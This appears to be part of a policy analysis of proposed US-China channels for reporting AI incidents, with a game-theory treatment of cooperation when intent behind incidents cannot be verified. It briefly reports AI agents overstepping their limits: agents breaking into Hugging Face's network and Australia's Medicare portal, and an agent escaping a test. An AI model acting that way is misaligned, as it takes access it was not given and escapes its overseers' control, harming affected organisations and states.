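Bessent was a little more specific in November, when he said that either government should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

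Meanwhile the militaries continued their own talks. Their working group on crisis communication and prevention held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2026). Its account mentions neither AI nor the promised memorandum. Later that month, officers meeting in Shanghai under the 1998 maritime agreement reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

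Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

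VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding. Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is consistent with Bessent's account but much vaguer. The Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian site Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans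 in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's wording leaves a large gap. A rule about major actions probably would not cover the drone that turned and hit the patrol boat in the imagined strait, though a rule about all military decisions would. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. Commanders would still be involved in the decisions, as the staff who prepared the Minab strike were.

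If the stricter version were adopted, a government that said no human had ordered an attack would be admitting that it had broken its promise. That would make its claim of an accident slightly more believable, because the claim is damaging to make, but it would also give an honest government a reason to keep quiet about a real accident.

Neither government announced in Shenzhen that the incident channel was working. It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place separately from the summit.

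### What would count as an incident

The two governments have publicly agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have not defined an incident, set a threshold for giving notice, named the people at each end or described what the receiving side should do. Specialists interviewed by VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

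Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have published the fullest definition. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The table applies the three tests to invented cases.

| Incident | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | Danger requiring a large-scale response (Karson and Koh) |
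|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agent enters a foreign health portal and changes nothing | Yes | No | No |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A naval drone rams a patrol boat and three sailors drown | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A chatbot's false report leads one navy to board the other country's ship, and nobody is hurt | No | Probably not | No |

Triolo and Chan were giving examples to a reporter, so they might well accept other cases. But if CNN's account of the Chinese cargo ship is right, the closest AI is known to have brought the two countries to a clash in 2026 was an incident of the last kind, which none of the three tests clearly covers.

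A low threshold for notification would produce many notices about minor intrusions. Each notice would embarrass a company, but the staff would get practice and a call would not be alarming in itself. With a high threshold, the first real call might come during a crisis, between people who had never spoken.

Triolo also points out that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a rule, American officials might not have been able to warn Australia about the Medicare intrusion before OpenAI did.

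Better reporting at home would make silence more suspicious, as the duty to call does under the 1971 accidents agreement, but it would also make a notice more reassuring. In an example with invented percentages, an innocent government finds out in time to give notice of 30% of accidental intrusions and always does so, while a guilty one sends a false notice 10% of the time. If the victim initially thinks an attack is 10% likely, a notice lowers its estimate to about 4%. If the innocent government could give notice of 90% of accidents, the estimate would fall to about 1%. Karson and Koh admit that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but think waiting for it to mature would take too long.

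### Red lines and a military hotline

Shortly before the September summit, two participants in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 published proposals aimed at more dangerous incidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the proposals and notes that neither government has publicly endorsed them.

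Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants the United States and China to give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on each other's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell the resulting attack from one that was ordered.

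The rule would make such accidents less likely, which may be enough to justify it. If an attack happened anyway, the rule would not help much in judging whether it was deliberate. The victim could not see whether a person had approved the attack, and trust in the rule could make an accident harder to believe, as China's confidence in American targeting did after the Belgrade bombing.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes similar red lines around nuclear weapons and their command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's two descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding suggest this is a real risk.

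Jiang also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries about automated exchanges in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. A government could use the hotline to report that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

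The last option would serve the same purpose as the word "unexplained" in the 1971 agreement. An attacker could send the same message, so its value would depend on the follow-up. If the two sides had agreed on a deadline for a fuller report, an attacker would have to invent an account consistent with what the victim's investigators had found by then.

### Two designs from IAPS

In the provisional design that Karson and Koh published in July, civilians would run the channel, because the two expect political shocks to disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones. The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI models. Using the channel would be voluntary, and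 regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep the staff in practice.

The channel would carry facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders. Its users could report, for example, what an agent did and which credentials it took. They would not use the channel to discuss who was behind an incident, exchange intelligence or handle clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state.

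*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a September report from the same institute by Godek and Karson Elmgren, makes a broader proposal. Elmgren also co-wrote the July design. The report proposes a standing body modelled on the maritime talks that began in 1998. The body would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for giving notice, and consult after incidents. It would have military and civilian subgroups, with technical officials and people from industry and cybersecurity.

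The review after an incident is an important addition because the July design concentrates on getting the first message through. The September report would also adapt existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world, so the collision in the strait would be handled through them. According to Karson and Koh, one of those channels, the Defense Telephone Link, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That would be too slow for the collision, because the patrol boat's government was due to meet at dawn.

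### Where an unexplained incident would go

Read literally, the July design covers unexplained incidents, because it excludes only clearly adversarial ones. Covering them seems right for a first message, but the choice of channel could itself mislead the other side.

If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's control system and investigators found the name of an American firm's server, Beijing would have to choose how to raise the incident before it knew whether an accusation was justified. By using the civilian channel, it would appear to accept that the intrusion may have been an accident, while a call on a military hotline would look like an accusation. A guilty American government would prefer the civilian channel, where nobody is allowed to ask who gave the order, so an American notice sent through it is weak evidence of innocence.

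The channel Bessent describes has a different weakness, because it relies on each government to report incidents involving its own country's models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim noticed first, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until days later. A channel that carried only warnings from the owner would have carried none during those days. The US–China channel should also let the victim ask whether an intruder belongs to someone in the other country.

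However, if the intruder is working for American intelligence, asking about it would reveal to Washington that China has found it, and the operators could then cover their tracks. Chinese security officials might therefore prefer to watch it for a week. But if it is a company's AI agent that has escaped from a test, nobody in the United States will know to stop it during that week.

Sisson, speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction is sound, but a caller who does not know the cause can't use it to choose a channel. An unexplained incident might start in one channel and move to another when investigators changed their minds. American diplomats could then be describing a malfunction to one set of Chinese officials while American officers answered accusations from another. Any difference between the two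 accounts would look like a lie, as Washington's corrections did after Belgrade.

Sorting incidents by target would avoid some of this, because the victim usually learns what the intruder reached before learning why. Sisson said both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A notice about a health portal could stay with technical staff whatever the cause, while one about nuclear command would go immediately to the leaders and both militaries. A government may still be unwilling to admit that anything has got into its nuclear systems.

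Karson and Koh still have a good reason to keep accusations out of the channel. The two governments accuse each other of hacking so often that these disputes might leave little time for anything else. The governments could keep most of the benefit of excluding accusations by accepting any incident whose cause is unknown and leaving arguments about blame to the later consultation that Godek and Elmgren propose. The first message would then imply nothing about intent, and the technical staff could keep exchanging facts after the diplomats began to argue.

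### Whether anyone would answer

All these designs assume that someone will answer the call. Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, doubts that Chinese officials would do so quickly. She points to calls they refused during the balloon crisis, and says the Chinese hierarchy discourages junior officers from taking any initiative with Americans. In her account, nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer.

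Karson and Koh propose connecting technical staff directly, without first sending a notice up the political chain. They chose the Cyberspace Administration partly for its expertise and partly because it is close to senior leaders. Freeman's objection probably applies to the Cyberspace Administration too, because a civilian official who tells Washington that a Chinese model has escaped is making an admission on behalf of the state, just as a military officer would be.

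But her objection applies mainly to messages from China. When the accident is American, a Chinese official only has to receive the notice and pass it on, which takes much less authority than explaining a Chinese failure. The channel may therefore work better for American accidents than for Chinese ones. Leaders could reduce the difference by approving some standard messages in advance. Karson and Koh suggest a shared template for notices. If it included a form that gave only the time, the system affected and the words "under investigation", a duty officer might be able to send it without asking anyone.

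Godek and Elmgren say precedent is encouraging because it shows that the two countries can sustain regular talks with a narrow scope. The precedent is mixed. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren use as their model. China later resumed them, so regular meetings can resume after a quarrel, but an incident channel has to work during one.

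In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI, and the Treasury has led the talks, so a Chinese official with an urgent question might not know whom to call. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, handles AI in its arms control department, along with nuclear weapons and missiles.

### How much more the relationship can bear

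Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can support. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. McGuire still says the talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

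Events in November partly support McGuire. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Chinese officials threatened countermeasures. If AI talks became a place to bargain over chips, as the Swiss talks did, the channel could become a concession that Beijing grants or withholds. Karson and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both expect to benefit about equally.

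Some evidence suggests that China's view of the risks has changed since 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models, according to ThePrint. If China is worried about accidents in American laboratories, it has a reason to want warning of them regardless of what happens to chip exports.

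Several specialists have a more modest standard for success than McGuire's remark might suggest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Triolo believes an incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high, provided the two governments can protect the sensitive information it carries.

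The militaries' meetings and the Shenzhen summit all went ahead despite the dispute over chips, so such disputes do not automatically end contact. But none of these meetings came just after one country's machine had harmed the other's citizens. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

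## Whether cooperation can hold when intent cannot be verified

Washington and Beijing could use the channel they agreed on in September 2026 to say that an incident was an accident, but neither government could check whether the other's claim was true. Firms in a cartel have a similar problem. Each has promised to limit its output to keep prices high, but none can see how much the others are selling. When the price falls, they cannot tell whether customers are buying less or another firm is secretly selling more.

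*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes how firms can cooperate without ever finding out whether one of them has cheated. If the price drops below a certain level, every firm abandons its production limit for a fixed time, then returns to it. These price wars hurt all the firms. A firm that cheats makes them more frequent and suffers in them too, so it may decide that cheating isn't worthwhile.

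The same reasoning applies to rival states, with an incident in place of a fall in price. Economists call this situation imperfect monitoring, because each side sees the incidents but not the other side's choices.

### Two rivals and a disguised attack

Suppose two countries, A and B, share a strait. In every period, such as a month or a year, each country chooses either to show restraint or to carry out an attack disguised as an accident. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

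| | B shows restraint | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries met only once, each would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual hostility. But they expect to meet again, and their discount factor is 0.9, which means a benefit in the next period is worth 0.9 times as much to them as the same benefit now.

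Neither country can see what the other chose, only whether an incident occurred. The probability of an incident is *p* if both show restraint and *q* if one of them attacks. Even *q* is well below 1, because a disguised attack may go unnoticed, as Stuxnet did for most of three years. The payoffs are averages that a country can't observe at the time, since a victim that could observe its loss directly would know it had been attacked.

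The two countries follow a simple rule. They show restraint until there is an incident, then both turn hostile for *T* periods and earn nothing, and then they return to restraint. Let *V* be the total value of following this rule, counted from the start of a period of restraint. A country gets 2 immediately. If there is no incident, it is in the same position one period later. If there is one, it returns to that position after *T* + 1 periods:

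V = 2 + 0.9(1 − p)V + p · 0.9^(T+1) · V

Solving for V gives

V = 2 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p) − p · 0.9^(T+1))

A country that attacks once gets 3 instead of 2, but the probability of hostility rises from *p* to *q*. The attack is not worthwhile if

3 + 0.9(1 − q)V + q · 0.9^(T+1) · V ≤ V

Substituting the first equation for the V on the right and simplifying gives

1 ≤ 0.9(q − p)(1 − 0.9^T)V

The 1 on the left is what the attacker gains today. The right side is its expected loss, which is the increase in the chance of an incident multiplied by the loss from *T* hostile periods. Checking a single attack is enough because, in games of this kind, if cheating once never benefits a country, no longer plan of cheating does either. Neither country wants to leave the hostile phase early on its own, because a country that shows restraint alone gets −1.

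Suppose incidents occur in 10% of periods under restraint and 50% when one side attacks. With one period of hostility, the right-hand side is about 0.66, so attacking is still worthwhile. With two periods it is about 1.17, so the shortest *T* that deters an attack is 2.

### What the rivals need to know

Longer hostility deters more, but only up to a point. Even if the countries never forgave an incident, the condition would still require

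q − p ≥ 0.056 + p/2

With accidents in 10% of periods, an attack must therefore raise the chance of an incident by about 10.6 percentage points, to about 21%. If *q* is lower than that, even permanent hostility is not enough. If accidents occur in only 2% of periods, the required increase falls to about 6.6 percentage points.

| Chance of an incident if one side attacks | Shortest hostility that works, with accidents in 10% of periods | With accidents in 2% of periods |
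|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 periods | 2 periods |
| 30% | 5 periods | 3 periods |
| 21% | 25 periods | 4 periods |
| 20% | None works | 4 periods |
| 10% | None works | 15 periods |

Under this rule the countries can cooperate without proving the intent behind any single incident. If the rule works, neither country attacks, so every incident is an accident and both governments can work that out. They turn hostile anyway, because otherwise a country could gain by disguising attacks as accidents. A government following this rule does not need to estimate the probability of an attack, unlike the cabinet that had to judge the drone's collision.

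Cooperation can hold only if cheating makes incidents noticeably more frequent. Making attacks look like accidents does not undermine it, because the countries respond to both in the same way. But hiding most attacks from the victim lowers *q*, which can make cooperation impossible.

Safer systems reduce both the gap that cooperation requires and the time that innocent countries spend punishing each other. When *q* is 50% and two periods of hostility follow each incident, each country gets the equivalent of a steady 1.71 per period if accidents occur in 10% of periods, and 1.93 if they occur in 2%.

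Unreliable machines can end cooperation even if they make disguised attacks no more tempting. Suppose two navies can only just sustain cooperation when the chance of an incident in any period is 2% if neither attacks and 10% if one does. Both then deploy autonomous vessels that raise these chances to 10% and 18%. An attack still makes an incident eight percentage points more likely, but cooperation now requires a larger gap, and no period of hostility after an incident, however long, can sustain it.

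All these figures are invented, and real governments don't follow a timetable. China's suspension of military exchanges after the Belgrade bombing looked something like the hostile phase, but China said it was responding to a deliberate attack. Few governments could tell their voters that they were punishing a rival for what they believed was an accident.

### Why forgiveness is hard to get right

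After an accident, both countries would be better off if they skipped the hostile phase. But if they always skip it, *T* is zero, an attack goes unpunished, and each will attack. With the figures above and two periods of hostility, they can skip it after up to about 16% of incidents, chosen at random, without making an attack worthwhile.

The countries could instead choose which incidents to forgive. Forgiving every incident followed by an apology would fail, because a guilty government would always apologise. Opened records work better, and if they are hard to forge they can help even when they aren't conclusive. In the drone example, an innocent owner opened its records 60% of the time and a guilty one 6%. If the countries turned hostile only when the owner refused, hostility would follow in about 4% of periods under restraint and 47% when one side attacked. Two periods of hostility would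 still be enough, and the benefit to each country would rise from 1.71 to about 1.87 per period.

Countries could also ignore minor incidents and respond severely to grave ones. The economist David Pearce, quoted in *Green Porter Model and APS1986* (2010), explains that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly is usually less efficient, because the wider range distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well. If grave incidents occur in 1% of periods when both sides show restraint and 15% when one side attacks, six periods of hostility after each grave incident would deter attacks and give each country an average payoff of about 1.92 per period, compared with 1.71 if they responded to every incident for two periods.

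A state could exploit this rule by keeping its attacks small enough to fall below the threshold. Six periods of hostility between nuclear powers may also be far worse than the zero in the table. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* uses a formal model in which the likelihood of an accidental nuclear exchange depends on how long a conventional conflict lasts. If each hostile period carries such a risk, a long punishment for an accident could do more damage than the attacks it was meant to deter.

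### Third parties and false flags

A third party that wants the two countries to fight can cause incidents itself. Suppose accidents occur in 10% of periods and an attack raises the chance of an incident to 25%. Responding to each incident with eight periods of hostility is then enough to sustain restraint. If a third party independently causes an incident in one period out of ten, the chance of an incident rises to 19% without an attack and 32.5% with one, and no length of hostility can sustain restraint. A real provocateur would be worse, because it would notice that each incident led to eight periods of hostility and would cause more incidents.

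*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers, one of which may get a chance to attack. The defender sees imperfect evidence and can perceive an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. A government that mistakes an accident for an attack makes the first of these errors, which the paper calls a false alarm.

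"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that one state's aggression makes others more aggressive. If a state starts attacking more often, the defender becomes more likely to blame it for any attack and less likely to blame anyone else. The other states then face less retaliation, so they attack more too. A defender that watches only its most dangerous rival therefore makes it somewhat safer for the others to attack.

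A state can also impersonate another state that is already under suspicion. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, an impersonator prefers to imitate aggressive states whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. The more the United States and China suspect each other, the more a third state can gain by impersonating one of them when it attacks the other.

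Investigators sometimes blame the wrong country for an attack even when nobody has tried to frame it. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while it was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

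Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. An alarm becomes better evidence of an attack, so the defender is more willing to act on it. This agrees with the result above about safer systems, though the reasoning differs between the two models.

Better forensics, by contrast, can backfire. In one of their examples, the United States sees an apparent attack from North Korean servers, which could be a false alarm. It retaliates two times out of three, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American investigators then discover code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in some attacks. When they don't find it, the United States is more inclined to think the alarm was false and retaliates only one time in three. North Korea now attacks a third of the time. Tools for examining AI systems could have the same effect if they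 sometimes prove sabotage, because a government may too readily treat the remaining cases as malfunctions.

Having a milder way to retaliate, perhaps shooting down a drone, can also weaken deterrence. An uncertain defender may choose it over a stronger response it would otherwise have used, so the attacker has less to fear. In Baliga and colleagues' model, having a stronger option always improves deterrence, but the model leaves out the wider consequences of using that option, such as making nuclear threats seem normal.

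A defender that can commit in advance should respond more strongly to some kinds of evidence, but possibly less strongly when it is unclear who was responsible. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, likewise recommend that American leaders retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't.

This advice seems to conflict with a rule that punishes every incident. The two differ partly because the advice comes from a model with only one round and several suspects, where punishing the wrong suspect does harm and there is no future cooperation to protect. The model also deals mainly with uncertainty about who attacked. If everyone knows whose drone rammed a boat and is unsure only whether it was deliberate, repeatedly letting such incidents go unpunished would still encourage the drone's owner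 to try again.

### When the two sides see different evidence

The repeated game assumes that both countries see the same incidents at the same time. This assumption can be unrealistic. For example, OpenAI notified the Australian government of the 2026 intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal 84 days after it happened.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese portal, and only China notices. China turns hostile for two periods without saying why. The United States sees an unprovoked attack and begins its own two periods of hostility, which end after China's. To China, the last American attacks look like a new offence, so it starts again. Each country attacks only in response to something it saw, but they may never return to restraint at the same time.

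Baliga and colleagues describe a related model that one of them, Alexander Wolitzky, published with Daron Acemoglu in 2014. In that model, a player cannot tell whether the other side or an earlier member of the player's own side started a conflict. This uncertainty produces cycles of conflict, which end when someone tries a peaceful act to see whether the other side will respond in kind.

An incident channel could therefore be useful even if neither government believes the other's explanations. Once China reports the break-in, both sides know that something happened and when, so they can at least start and end their hostility at the same time. But they must still agree on what counts as an incident. After the Reaper collision over the Black Sea in 2023, for example, Russia denied that its fighter had touched the drone.

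### Whether ambiguity helps leaders hold back

So far, doubt about an incident has been an obstacle to cooperation, but Carson (2018) argues in *Secret Wars* that leaving actions unacknowledged can help rivals keep a war small.

John Schuessler's review in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (introduced by Goddard, 2020) describes the book's most striking case. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fight in the air war. Soviet pilots took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953. American intelligence soon detected them, but the US government kept quiet.

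According to Carson, publicity would have increased the pressure on American leaders to retaliate against the Soviet Union. Silence also showed each government that the other wanted to limit the war. Carson examined 16 interventions in four wars. Schuessler counts 12 in which Carson's explanation fits both the outcome and the reasons behind it.

The same logic could apply to an AI incident. A leader who can say that a machine probably malfunctioned has a way to avoid retaliating without looking weak, and a rival that offers this explanation may be asking for restraint. Pakistan held back in 2022 while it was still unclear why the Indian missile had been launched. If investigators had quickly and publicly proved that India was testing Pakistan's defences, the Pakistani government would have found it harder to do nothing.

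But American officials in the Korean War knew who was flying the aircraft; only the public did not. Carson's cases therefore support keeping an incident private, but they don't show that governments benefit from being unsure about each other's intentions. Two governments could share everything they knew confidentially and still say very little in public. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview published by E-International Relations, Carson says that publicising a violation can make other states doubt that anybody is following the rules. He and Allison Carnegie found that the US government had kept intelligence about some countries' nuclear programmes quiet partly for this reason.

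Such silence may be difficult to keep when an incident involves AI. Hugging Face did not yet know whose autonomous system had broken into its network when it announced the break-in. A company can make such an announcement without waiting for diplomats to agree on what to tell the public.

Carson's reviewers also doubt how far the theory extends. Schuessler points out that the great powers in these wars could tolerate defeat, and says the theory would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks argues that democratic leaders who act in secret may look passive, and may be accused of evading democratic controls if the secret gets out. Carson replies that a leader can combine a limited public response with a riskier secret one, as the United States did in Vietnam and Laos. Another review, Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, objects that governments usually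 care more about their political goals than about keeping the conflict limited.

In the interview, Carson himself identifies the most serious drawback, which is that a state may intervene more often if it expects its rival to keep quiet, because intervening is then less risky. Forgiveness creates the same problem in the repeated game. Ambiguity may help leaders get out of a crisis, but it also gives a state that learns to rely on it more reason to cause another.

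### Whether wars really start by accident

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, one of the best-known sceptics about accidental war, argued that Russia's leaders understood in July 1914 that general mobilisation would almost certainly mean war, and ordered it anyway. On his view, they made a terrible choice without losing control. His argument contradicts a popular account of the First World War, the usual example of accidental war, in which rigid mobilisation plans forced governments into a conflict that none of them wanted.

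In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) also holds that modern research traces the war to deliberate choices, and complains that theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea of accidental war. But the introduction to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum on the war's origins says that scholars still can't agree on them after more than a century. It adds that two other contributors, Copeland and Schuker, found Trachtenberg's essay interesting but flawed.

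More recent cases support the sceptics. Lin-Greenberg notes that an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024 without starting a war between the United States and Iran. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, accept that governments should try to prevent military accidents, but say that a mishap can be a pretext for war, not its cause. On their view, Beijing would use a collision in the strait to justify a war only if it had already decided to fight.

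Others think the danger is real. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* argues that fear and wounded pride between a rising and an established power could turn an accidental collision or a third-party provocation into war. CISSM's *Renovating Arms Control through Reassurance* warns that, with advanced technology, an unplanned chain of events might be as destructive as an intentional war. Neither argument depends on a past war that clearly began this way.

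The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the imagined collision. If the cabinet mistook an accident for an attack and ordered the shelling of a naval base, the resulting war would be deliberate in Trachtenberg's sense, because leaders chose it, but it would not have happened without the accident. The sceptics have good evidence that governments rarely lose control of their forces, but less evidence that governments will always interpret an incident correctly.

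If leaders nearly always hold back after an incident, as the sceptics' evidence suggests, accidents are less likely to start wars, but disguised attacks are also less likely to be punished. A state that expected such restraint might send more drones over its neighbour's border. The likely result would be repeated small attacks and a gradual loss of cooperation, even if a major war remained improbable.

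Whether cooperation can hold depends largely on whether governments can safely wait before responding. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), Thomas Schelling argued for nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so did not have to fire at the first warning. Leaders with such forces could take longer to decide whether an alarm was real, a malfunction or mischief. The sceptics' case also depends on leaders having that time, so it would be much weaker for two fleets of autonomous vessels that could return fire before any leader had decided to.
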